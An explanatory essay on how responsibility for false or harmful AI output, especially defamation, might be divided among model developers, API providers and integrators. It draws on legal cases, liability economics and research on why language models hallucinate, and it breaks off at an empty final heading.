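# Who should catch harmful output in an AI product built by several companies

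## The companies behind an AI answer and the harms it can do

An AI product that answers questions is usually built by several companies. One trains a large language model, a program that learns from a huge amount of text and generates new text a word or part of a word at a time. Another runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. A third builds the website or app that people use. When the product shows someone a harmful answer, each of these companies had some chance to stop it, and regulators and courts are still working out which of them should have.

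The base-model developer trains the model and decides how to release it. The API provider runs the model and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send text to another's and receive text back. The integrator builds a product on the model and shows its output to users.

The developer and the API provider are often, but not always, the same firm. Some developers release complete models to the public, while others allow only restricted access through an API, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains. Once a model is public, any company with the hardware can host it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) lists hosting services separately from model developers, but warns that the distinctions between the parties are often unclear. One company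 can also hold several roles. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents for links between AI organisations and found about 9,700. OpenAI appears in the paper as a research lab, a supplier of models to others and the operator of its own chatbot. The search started from 36 large model providers, so it probably undercounts small integrators.

Legal writing uses other words for these roles, and uses "deployer" in two senses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act separates providers of general-purpose models from providers of the systems that contain them, and both from "deployers", who use a system under their own authority. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find that usage unhelpful and keep "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model to a particular purpose,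 a role close to the integrator's. Under the Act, that firm would probably be a provider, and it could also be a deployer. For example, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents that follows the Act's definitions, treats a platform whose own AI answers the public as the deployer of that AI.

### One answer, from training to screen

Suppose a small firm sells a tool that summarises the reputation of local tradespeople. The firm pays another company for access to a hosted model rather than training its own. A customer types in the name of a plumber she is thinking of hiring, and the tool displays a paragraph about him that includes a false statement that he has a conviction for fraud.

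The plumber is invented, but a solar contractor in Minnesota has described much the same experience. According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), a New York Times report, sales staff at Wolf River Electric noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024 and asked the former customers why. They had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the government had never sued the company.

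The false statement about the plumber could have entered the paragraph at almost any point between training and the customer's screen. Training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which words the model generates in response to an input. The weights contain no separate record of the plumber that anyone could correct. If his name appeared in the training text, it had only a slight effect on the weights, mixed in with the effects of everyone else's names. The model can generate a fluent sentence about him whether or not his name appeared there.

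The API provider loads the weights onto its servers and sells access to the model. Each request from the reputation tool combines the customer's query with text that the integrator has added. This text includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer normally never sees. It might instruct the model to summarise a tradesperson in four sentences and mention any legal trouble. Such an instruction biases the output, because it makes legal trouble part of the expected answer whether or not there is any.

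In a tool like this one, the rest of the bundle is retrieved documents. The integrator's software searches reviews, news and perhaps court records for the plumber's name and pastes what it finds into the request. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding, and use it because it tends to make answers more accurate and current. It also adds a new source of error, since a search by name can't distinguish the plumber from another man with the same name and a criminal record.

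Then the model generates its reply. The reply may repeat a document, combine two documents or contain something that appears in none of them, an error known as hallucination. The API provider can inspect the request and the reply as they pass through its servers, but the integrator's software may still change the reply before the customer reads it. This post-processing may shorten the text, translate it or fit it into a template. Suppose the reply correctly stated that a former client had accused the plumber of fraud, and that a court had convicted a different man of the same name. If the software trims this to one line, the result can falsely state that the plumber was convicted. Finally, the integrator displays the text with any links and warnings it chooses to add. What the customer sees is the final output, and the integrator is the only company sure to have a copy of it.

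Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor in such a chain has a complete picture of how the system works. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable, though they fit it to the setting where the harm occurs. The plumber is in a worse position than any of them. Reed and colleagues would call him a recipient, someone who experiences the system's action without having helped produce it. He may first learn of the sentence by asking why a customer went elsewhere, as Wolf River did.

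A single company can hold all three roles, as Google does for AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with many of its search results. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes a customised version of its Gemini model working with the company's ranking systems. According to Google's guidance for website owners, the model generates a set of related queries, the search systems fetch pages from Google's index, and the answer appears with links to pages that support it. Google also decides when an overview appears, runs the safety filters and words the warning, in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that overviews "can and will make mistakes". Apart from the web pages themselves, Google controls every step at which an error could enter. A Munich court, LG München I (2026), has treated the overviews as Google's own content.

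As one precaution, Google has tried to limit overviews on searches for which the web holds little reliable material, a situation it calls a "data void". This matters for people like the plumber, because a search for a tradesman with a few dozen reviews presumably often falls into a data void. A small integrator whose whole product is answering such searches can't limit its answers in the same way without losing most of what it sells.

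### Harm in the words and harm in the facts

Some harmful output, such as a death threat, is recognisable from the words alone, even to a reader who knows nothing about the people involved. This is content harm, the kind most safety filters look for. Claim-level harm depends on a particular statement being false, which a reader may not be able to tell from the words.

Wolf River Electric's (2025) complaint against Google reproduces an overview stating that "Wolf River Electric is currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General". The overview then lists the supposed allegations, including misleading customers about savings, high-pressure selling and hidden fees. It reads like careful consumer reporting, and it would be a useful warning if it named a firm that the attorney general really had sued. The sentence about the plumber would also be useful if it were true, because a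 customer about to pay a deposit has good reason to want to know about a fraud conviction. A rule that removed all accusations of crime would protect plumbers who are falsely accused, but it would also hide real convictions from customers.

Companies that test and run models already treat the two harms separately to some extent. Google describes one set of protections against hateful, explicit or shocking material and a separate check for factual support, the comparison with web results. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, covers defamation of private persons under its own heading. The testers tried to get the models to accept a nonexistent lawsuit as real, and to write partly wrong biographies that would still identify a real person. The models rejected the invented lawsuit almost every time, except in the one low-resource language tested (a language with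 little text available for training). That is encouraging, but the lawsuit test supplied a false claim for the models to reject, so it doesn't show whether they would make one up when a customer types only a plumber's name.

The two harms can overlap in one sentence. In Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a filmmaker and activist lists 22 outputs from Google's AI products that he alleges are false. Several accuse him of rape or sexual assault, and a filter for sexual content might flag them. Another accuses him of lying about serving in the military, which such a filter would have no reason to flag. Even when the filter did flag an accusation, it would be responding to the vocabulary rather than the falsehood, and it would flag an accurate news report about a real offender just as easily.

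### What makes a false statement defamatory

Defamation is the main legal name for claim-level harm to a person's reputation. It is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that is communicated to someone else, is damaging, and is made with some degree of fault. EFF's *Defamation*, part of a legal treatise by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gives the usual American version of these elements, though states word them differently. The Delaware Superior Court lists five elements for Delaware, and fault is not among them, while the Tennessee formula it quotes requires at least negligence in failing to find out whether the statement was true.

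Most of the elements are easy to find in the plumber's case. A conviction is a fact that anyone can look up, unlike the opinion that he is a bad plumber. The tool names him and shows the statement to a customer, and "publication" in the legal sense requires only one such reader. The damage is the lost job, though he may not have to prove it. Under the doctrine of defamation per se, a plaintiff need not show a specific loss for certain kinds of accusation, traditionally including a false accusation of serious crime.

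Fault is harder to establish. The plumber is a private individual, so he would generally have to show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; spite is not required. Both tests depend on a state of mind or a standard of conduct, and a language model has neither in the sense the law intends. *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), written by two lawyers for Bloomberg Government, predicts that courts will instead consider whether the company was reckless in designing or deploying the model, or in leaving a falsehood uncorrected after notice (a complaint about the particular output). It also raises the question, which comes before fault, of whether the legal publisher is the system's owner, developer or deployer.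 For the reputation tool, those may be different companies, and one company is not automatically at fault for another's carelessness.

In the common-law provinces of Canada, the burden can instead fall on the defendant. The plaintiff first has to show that the statement is defamatory, refers to him and reached someone else, and it is then up to the defendant to raise truth as a defence. An integrator selling the same tool in Toronto and Nashville would therefore face rather different lawsuits over the same statement.

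### Counting what a check catches

A company that wants to stop such sentences before anyone reads them needs an automatic check, and two numbers describe how well a check works. The catch rate is the share of bad outputs that the check flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags wrongly. Suppose the firm behind the reputation tool collects 1,000 statements about tradespeople, has someone establish which are true, and runs a check over all of them. The counts, invented for illustration, might look like this:

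| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False statements | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True statements | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The catch rate is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is 95 out of 950, or 10 percent. Judging a check takes both rates, because a check that flags everything has a perfect catch rate and a check that flags nothing never raises a false alarm. Many checks produce a score, and the company chooses the cut-off above which a statement counts as suspect. Lowering the cut-off generally raises both rates.

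Checking whether 1,000 statements are true is slow, so tests of fact-checking systems often count unsupported claims, which the available evidence does not back, instead of false ones. Some unsupported claims are true, so a high catch rate for unsupported claims is not quite the same as a high catch rate for false ones.

The two rates also don't account for how common false statements are. The check in the table wrongly flags only one true statement in ten, but 95 of the 135 statements it flags are true, so about 70 percent of its alarms are mistaken. If the tool improved until just 5 statements in 1,000 were false, a check with the same two rates would catch 4 of the 5 and flag about 100 true ones. The firm would have to delete or re-examine roughly 25 accurate statements for every false one it stopped, and some of the 25 would be warnings about tradespeople who really do have convictions.

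## Arguments for placing the duty upstream, downstream or with both

The firm behind the reputation tool could run such a check itself, or leave it to the company that hosts the model or the one that trained it. Who should run it depends partly on what each company can see and change. The table assumes three separate companies, but a firm with two roles can see and change what either role allows.

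| | Base-model developer | API provider | Integrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Yes | No | Only what the developer publishes |
| Traffic across customers | No | Yes, for every product it serves | Only its own |
| The product's purpose | Only in general terms | Partly, from the system prompt | Yes |
| Source documents | No | The text pasted into the request | Yes, and where they came from |
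| Final output | No | The model's reply, before later editing | Yes |
| What it can change | Training, weights, terms of release | Filters on requests and replies, who has access | Instructions, search, checks, editing, whether to show an answer at all |

Suppose first that the model made up the plumber's conviction. The developer could have trained the model to make things up less often, but that training would have addressed invented statements in general, not this one specifically. The API provider had the retrieved documents and the reply on its servers at the same time, so its software could have detected that no document mentioned a conviction. The integrator could have detected this too.

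If the search returned a court record about another man of the same name, comparing the reply with the documents would find nothing wrong, because the document does report a conviction. Catching the error requires comparing addresses or licence numbers, and the integrator is the company that can build its search to do that. If the integrator's trimming software instead turned an accusation into a conviction, the error arose only after the reply had left the API provider's servers.

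If five reputation tools use the same API provider and all produce the same false sentence, only the provider's records contain all five copies. This is its one advantage over the other two companies. Even so, none of the three companies knows whether the plumber has a conviction. He could tell them, but nobody asks him before the tool displays the paragraph.

### The case for the developer

A developer that makes its model less prone to inventing criminal convictions improves every product built on the model, including products whose makers have never thought about defamation. Otherwise each integrator must deal with the same weakness separately, and many integrators are small firms. *Regulating AI Agents* says model developers have greater expertise and resources. It also warns that software suppliers have sometimes left managing risks to users who had little practical control over them.

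Small firms also have little bargaining power. Norhashim, in *Responsibility for AI*, reports a discussion among people from industry, government and universities, convened by the research programme AI Singapore. Participants noted that an integrator with few developers to choose from may be offered a contract on a "take it or leave it" basis. They also debated whether a developer resembles a supplier of raw materials or a maker of components. A steel mill isn't responsible for everything people build from steel, whereas a brake manufacturer is responsible for its brakes. The more a developer's design choices affect the finished product, and the less anyone else can find out about them, the more the developer resembles the brake manufacturer. The developer of a closed language model seems to fit that description fairly well, because an integrator can't inspect the training that made the model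 more or less likely to invent a conviction.

However, the developer has to act before anyone knows what the model will be used for. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, illustrate this with phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A phishing email may ask someone to open a link before a deadline, as ordinary work emails do. The malicious part is the webpage it links to, which the model never receives. To make a model refuse all phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must sit mainly outside the model. Accusations pose the same problem. A developer that trained its model never to write "convicted of fraud" would break the reputation tool and every product that summarises court news.

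Defenders of an upstream duty can answer that the essay is about people who misuse models, as Narayanan and Kapoor state. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude reliance on wrong answers from its scope and accept that studying models makes sense for that problem, citing an investigation in which most models often answered questions about an election incorrectly. A tester can likewise measure how often a model invents convictions without knowing which product will use it. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to the essay that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

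This answer is sound, but it supports only part of the upstream position. It justifies a duty for the developer to reduce how often the model makes things up overall and to tell customers how often that happens. The developer never sees the sentence about the plumber, so the answer can't justify a duty to catch it.

### The case for the integrator

Network engineers faced a similar question in the early 1980s. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers how to move a file from one computer to another without damage. The disk may misread the file, software may miscopy it, the network may lose or alter a piece, and either computer may crash. The network's designers can add error checks to their part of the transfer, but these can't catch disk or copying errors, so the program receiving the file still has to check the finished copy against the original.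 It can do this with a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. With that check in place, the network's own checks reduce how often the transfer has to start again but don't affect whether the final copy is correct.

According to the end-to-end argument, a job belongs in the application at the end point if only that application has the information to do it completely. Partial versions lower down are then useful mainly for performance.

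Saltzer and colleagues also describe a case at MIT in which programmers relied on the partial version. The network checked each packet of data as it travelled between gateways, the computers that joined the local networks, and the programmers assumed that this protected the data for the whole journey. But one gateway was swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data inside its own memory, where the check didn't apply. The source files of an operating system passed through that gateway repeatedly, and their owners had to correct the damaged files by hand from old listings. An integrator that relies on the API provider's filter is in much the same position, because the filter runs before the integrator's own software edits the reply.

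A check at a lower layer can also be less efficient. Saltzer and colleagues give two reasons: the check runs even for applications that don't need it, and the lower layer may have less information to work with. For example, an API provider that fact-checked every reply would waste computation on short stories.

The right rule also depends on the product, and the integrator is the company that knows what the product is. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that many developers accept refusing all nude images to prevent abusive ones, whereas refusing all emails is hard to justify. Refusing to repeat accusations against named people may be justified in one product but not in another. A homework app would lose almost none of its usefulness by refusing, but the reputation tool would lose much of its value.

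A program that receives a file can test its copy against the original, but the integrator has no original of the plumber's record. It can compare the final text with the documents it retrieved, which would catch an invented conviction or a bad edit but not an accurate report about the wrong man. The integrator may also have little incentive to check carefully. Moors's *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* treats trust as a criterion for deciding where to place a function, and the plumber has no particular reason to trust a firm whose income comes from the people reading about him.

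The integrator still has options that the other two companies lack. It can restrict its searches to records that match a licence number, buy a checking service, leave criminal records out of the product, or withhold any paragraph it can't verify. A firm that is too small to do any of these arguably shouldn't publish accusations about strangers.

Saltzer and colleagues don't present their argument as an absolute rule, and one of their examples suggests how much checking the integrator should do. A little damage to the sound of a phone call is harmless because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat something. A recorded message needs more accuracy because the speaker has gone by the time someone plays it. The person playing the recording can at least hear noise on it, but nothing about a false conviction prompts the plumber's customer to ask again. The integrator therefore has to do checking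 that a phone network can leave to the callers.

The end-to-end argument still requires some effort from the lower layers. If a network loses one message in a hundred and a file takes 100 messages, only about 37 percent of files arrive whole at the first attempt, so some reliability in the lower layers is clearly worth building in. Similarly, if each statement in a ten-statement summary has a 99 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, about one summary in ten contains an error. With a worse model, the integrator would have to withhold or repair a large share of the summaries.

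### Duties that follow control

A third position gives each company a duty over the part of the process it controls. Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility by each actor's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. They would still hold the regulated firm that uses the AI primarily responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies a similar principle to ownership, arguing that being recorded as the owner of a finished AI system doesn't make a company responsible for layers it cannot control.

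In the plumber's case, the developer would answer for how often its model invents accusations and for disclosing that weakness. The API provider would answer for acting on patterns that only it can see. The integrator would answer for matching identities, editing and the final text. These duties depend on one another: *Regulating AI Agents* points out that firms building on a model need assurances about its behaviour and information about its limits, which only the developer can supply.

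*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) supports shared duties with a mathematical model in which a developer builds a general technology and a specialist adapts it. In the model, a weak safety minimum for the specialist alone can make the product less safe than having no rule, because the developer can leave the safety work to the specialist. Suitable minimums for both produce better results than regulating either alone. These findings rest on assumptions about costs and revenue, not on observations of companies. The model also treats safety as a single quantity that both parties can increase. This assumption fits an AI system's general tendency to make things up better than it fits a specific error such as confusing two plumbers, which the developer can do little to prevent.

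Shared duties could leave the plumber facing three companies, each blaming the other two. Companies also partly choose how much control they have. An API provider that keeps no records and examines no replies can truthfully say it didn't know about the problem.

The position would be more workable if the law assigned separate tasks instead of shares in one vague duty to prevent harm. The law could also judge a company by the control it could reasonably have exercised, so that a provider gains nothing by refusing to check for harmful output. Separate tasks help when everyone knows which step failed, but if nobody can tell whether the model or the trimming software produced the false line, the plumber also needs a rule about who has to prove what.

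### The cheapest cost avoider

The economics of law offers a rule that seems to avoid dividing the duty. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain the reasoning in a survey of liability rules. If bargaining cost nothing, the people involved would arrange for that party to prevent the accident. In practice they can't, so a court places the cost on the party who would have agreed to take the precaution. The plumber, for example, can't bargain with a company he has never heard of. Calabresi and Hirschoff later drew on the same idea in a test for strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault.

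To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose the reputation tool regularly confuses tradespeople who share a name, and the false statements cost them $50,000 a year. The integrator could prevent all of this harm for $5,000 a year by matching licence numbers. The developer could also prevent it, by training the model to withhold an accusation whenever the person's identity is in doubt, but that would cost $400,000 a year. The integrator is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, and the developer's fix would cost eight times as much as the harm.

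But if 200 similar products use the same model, their integrators would together spend $1 million to avoid $10 million of harm, which the developer could avoid for $400,000. The developer is then the cheapest cost avoider. At $5,000 per integrator, this is true for any number of products above 80. A court hearing one plumber's claim would have no obvious reason to consider how many products use the model.

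As Schäfer and Schönenberger explain, the rule is meant for accidents that either party could prevent alone. Preventing many AI errors probably requires action from both. For example, the developer might train the model to mark statements that have no source, and the integrator might change its software to delete marked statements. Neither change does much good without the other. The figures below, again invented, are in thousands of dollars a year.

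| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining harm | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Developer alone | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Integrator alone | 15 | 90 | 105 |
| Both | 35 | 10 | 45 |

The integrator's precaution costs less, so the rule seems to place the duty on the integrator. But the integrator would spend 15 to avoid 10 of harm, so it would do better to skip the precaution and pay the damages. The good outcome requires both companies to act.

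Schäfer and Schönenberger express the aim as minimising c(x) + c(y) + d(x, y), where x and y are the levels of care the two parties take, c is the cost of care and d is the expected harm. Because d depends on x and y together, the best level of care for one party depends on what the other does. The formula works equally well for two companies, although Schäfer and Schönenberger use it for an injurer and a victim.

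Splitting the damages in fixed proportions doesn't solve the problem, because each company then saves only a fraction of the damages it prevents. Suppose the developer always pays 20 percent of the damages. If the integrator acts, the developer's precaution reduces harm by 80 but saves the developer only 16. The precaution costs 20, so the developer doesn't take it.

A negligence rule works better in this example. A company has to pay for the harm if it falls short of its own required standard and owes nothing if it meets it, so both companies find it cheaper to take care. The remaining 10 of harm then falls on people like the plumber. The court also has to know the right standard for each company, and reliable figures for an AI product's precautions may be hard to get.

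A product can meet the correct standard of care and still not be worth offering. Schäfer and Schönenberger give the example of an activity worth 100 to the person doing it, where precautions cost 80 and still leave 30 in harm to others. Under negligence, that person takes the precautions and gains 20, while others lose 30. Under strict liability, the person would also have to pay for the harm, so the activity would be unprofitable and would stop. A reputation tool could be in the same position even with every sensible check in place. But strict liability deters too little when some victims never sue, and the plumber may never learn why he lost the job.

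### Proposals for dividing responsibility

Feng's *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* proposes duties under German tort law that increase with a company's control over monitoring and filtering. A downstream company would have to block an output once it knew that the particular output was unlawful, or when this was too obvious to miss. It would normally learn this from a notice. Developers that supply models to businesses or release them openly would not have to filter outputs or act on notices, because their business customers control how the model is used. A developer that also offers its model directly to the public would have to filter outputs from that service.

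For some products, Feng would require companies to check for unlawful output without waiting for a notice. Feng's example is a Chinese image platform where users could train and share add-ons that reliably reproduced the character Ultraman. Feng would also protect companies that check voluntarily, so that checking alone doesn't count as knowledge of every unlawful output. Without that protection, a company could reduce its legal risk by not checking.

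Under this scheme, the plumber would write to the integrator, which would have to block the false sentence and close variations of it. Feng acknowledges that a filter comparing output with known material can't detect false factual statements, so at least one customer will probably have read the sentence before the integrator blocks it. If four other tools on the same model repeat it, the plumber has to find each of them and write again, while the developer may ignore his letter. The developer's exemption seems too broad when the fault lies in the model. The stricter duty seems to suit a tool that publishes accusations about private individuals, but Feng thinks a Kiel court went too far when it held a company-information portal liable without notice.

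*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) divides an AI system into five layers: the training objective, the training itself, deployment, the user's prompt and oversight after release. It bases each party's share of liability on how far the party's intentions shaped the harmful output and how foreseeable the harm was. Someone who makes a die that always lands on six intends a six, whereas the maker of a fair die chooses only the odds. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer would be responsible for the odds of harmful output, including whether a reasonable alternative design could have lowered them, and less responsible for any single output.

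In the reputation tool's system prompt, the integrator asks for "any legal trouble", which is much more specific than anything the developer chose. The integrator would probably bear the largest share of liability, and the customer who typed a name would bear almost none. Where the parties' contributions to the harm can't be separated, Hilbert would apply joint and several liability. The injured person can then collect the whole sum from any responsible party, which has to recover the other parties' shares from them.

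Hilbert's suggestions about the burden of proof may matter more to the plumber than the percentages, because the plumber has a screenshot at best, while the companies have the prompts, documents and replies. One suggestion draws on the US Superfund system for cleaning up polluted sites, under which, in Hilbert's account, each contributing party is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. Hilbert also describes a presumption that a system is defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company could rebut this by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If the integrator had to prove that the false line came from the model and not from its own trimming software, it would have a strong reason to keep the model's original reply.

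*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) apportions responsibility by giving each party p a score, R[p, ω, d], between 0 and 1 for harmful event ω along dimension d. Each dimension has a recorded weight. If "caused the error" and "could have stopped it" were two dimensions, the integrator might score high on both after a bad edit, while the API provider scored zero on both. When records are incomplete, the method still identifies the parties, but it can't base the scores on what each one caused. The formula also doesn't determine the weights, so a dispute over whether causing an error matters more than failing to stop it would become a dispute over the weights.

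Apportionment also matters when one party can't pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, warns that jurors may shift blame from the company deploying an AI system to its user, who usually has less money to compensate the victim. It proposes joint and several liability among negligent deployers and users, and accepts that this could burden small and medium-sized companies. A small integrator might have to pay the plumber's whole loss and then pursue a much larger company for its share. With strictly proportional shares, the plumber bears the risk that one party can't pay. If the integrator owes 70 percent and goes bankrupt, the plumber recovers at most 30 percent of his loss from everyone else.

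## What training the base model can and cannot prevent

Most of what a developer can do about the plumber's false conviction happens before the reputation tool exists. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In the second, called post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further so that the model answers questions, follows instructions and behaves as the developer prefers. The model learns to refuse dangerous requests, answer "I don't know" and keep to supplied documents mainly during post-training.

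To teach a model to refuse, the developer trains it on requests it should decline, paired with refusals. The developer also adds harmless requests that look similar, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything containing the word "kill". This works reasonably well for content harm such as threats, but the model has no reason to refuse a request to summarise a plumber's reputation. The developer could train the model never to mention a private person's criminal record unless a document in the request reports one. That would prevent some invented records, but the model could still confuse two men with the same name.

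Training a model to abstain, which means giving an answer such as "I don't know", requires questions that it can't answer. A developer can find them by asking the model thousands of questions with known answers, several times each, and noting where the replies are wrong or contradict one another. It then trains the model to abstain on those questions, in the hope that the model will also abstain on others where it is equally unreliable. Earlier research cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this hope, because it found signals inside models that help predict whether an answer is correct.

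For tools that supply documents, the developer can reward replies that the documents support and penalise replies that add unsupported claims. Human raters or an automatic claim checker assess the replies.

Kalai and colleagues also credit training on human and AI feedback with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. These are comparatively easy to reduce because the same falsehoods recur and the trainers know the truth. Nobody at the developer has heard of the plumber, so falsehoods about that person are harder to train away.

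### Why pretraining produces plausible falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, show mathematically that a pretrained model would make errors even if every sentence it learned from were true.

The proof compares writing with sorting. Suppose half the sentences in a pile are true and come from the training text, the other half are wrong and picked at random, and the task is to separate them. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every sentence. If there are |E| possible wrong sentences, the rule is to accept a sentence when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and reject it otherwise.

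Suppose the model accepts a share *a* of the wrong sentences and rejects a share *b* of the true text. Each accepted wrong sentence has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will generate one of them at least a share *a* of the time. A pretrained model gives the accepted sentences roughly the same total probability as they have in the training text, which leaves about *b* for the rejected ones. True sentences can account for very little of that, because there are few of them and each has a low probability. Nearly all of *b* therefore goes to wrong sentences too, and the model generates errors at a rate of at least about *a* + *b*. Each half of the pile counts for half of the sorting score, so the sorting error is (*a* + *b*)/2, and the model makes errors in writing at least about twice as often as in sorting.

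The exact statement is

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid sentences. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's total probability for the accepted sentences differs from their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training looks for exactly such improvements.

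For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percent. A model that sorts birthday statements with a 10 percent error rate will state wrong birthdays at least 19.5 percent of the time, less δ. A good model rarely misspells anything because spelling follows patterns, which let it sort spellings almost perfectly. But if it hasn't read someone's birthday, it can't work it out from other people's, because birthdays follow no pattern.

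### The floor set by facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific lower bound on the error rate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. The pretrained model's error rate on these facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

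Facts that appear only once in the training text predict errors because they indicate how many questions will concern people the text never mentioned. This reasoning comes from an estimator of Alan Turing's. If many items in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many more, and the share of single appearances estimates the chance that the next item will be new.

To see the size of the effect, suppose the training text contains 10 million statements giving the day and month on which some tradesperson first received a licence. In 3 million of them, the date appears nowhere else. The share of single appearances, *s*, is then 0.30. With N statements and at least |E| wrong answers to each question, the full bound is

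error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

and it holds with at least 99 percent probability. Here it gives 0.30 − 0.005 − 0.042, so at least 25 percent of the model's answers would be wrong, less δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable training method can get down to about *s*, which is 30 percent in this example, so the floor is not far below what is achievable.

These figures average over everyone in the text, and frequently mentioned people count for more. A model seldom gets Einstein's birthday wrong. The reputation tool's customers ask about small local firms. If the training text never mentions 80 percent of those firms, a pretrained model that always named a date would be wrong about nearly all of the unmentioned ones. Adding more training text helps only if the new text mentions the plumber, and much of what people write about him is probably a few reviews.

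The theorem applies less well to a false conviction than to a false date. "Does he have a conviction?" has only one wrong answer, so the term 2/|E| equals 2 and the bound is uninformative. The model can also learn a pattern, since most plumbers have no fraud conviction and "no" is usually right. The error probably starts when the integrator's prompt includes a request for "any legal trouble" and the reply begins as though there were some. The model then has to fill in a charge, a court and a year, which are the kind of details the theorem covers.

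### Why models still guess after post-training

The floor applies only to pretrained models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make anything up. Post-training could bring a model much closer to this, but the model would answer fewer questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from making this tradeoff.

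Suppose a test asks what year the plumber opened his business, and the model's best guess has a 25 percent chance of being right. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing earns 0.25 points on average and abstaining earns none. Under this scoring, guessing has a higher average score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

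Their remedy is to tell the model in each question to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The 25 percent guess now earns 0.25 − 0.75 × 3, or −2 points on average, so abstaining, which earns 0, is better. At exactly 75 percent confidence, answering and abstaining earn the same on average.

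OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. The first three columns below are OpenAI's figures per 100 questions, and the scores are calculated from them.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
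| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

By accuracy alone, the model that was wrong three times out of four is the better one.

In a later Nature article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple precaution on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the precaution raised every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

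The argument about tests is less conclusive than the one about pretraining. It proves that guessing raises a model's average score under the usual scoring rules, but not that those rules are the main reason models guess. Customers may also prefer a model that always gives an answer.

Developers who want a model to abstain from answering can evidently train it to do so. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't get right, which also include partial answers and abstentions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but a net score of only 46. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, as the description suggests, Fable 5.1 answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly.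 By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. The choice between Fable 5.1 and Carbon is debatable for a homework app, but a firm that publishes statements about strangers should choose Carbon.

### How often current systems still err

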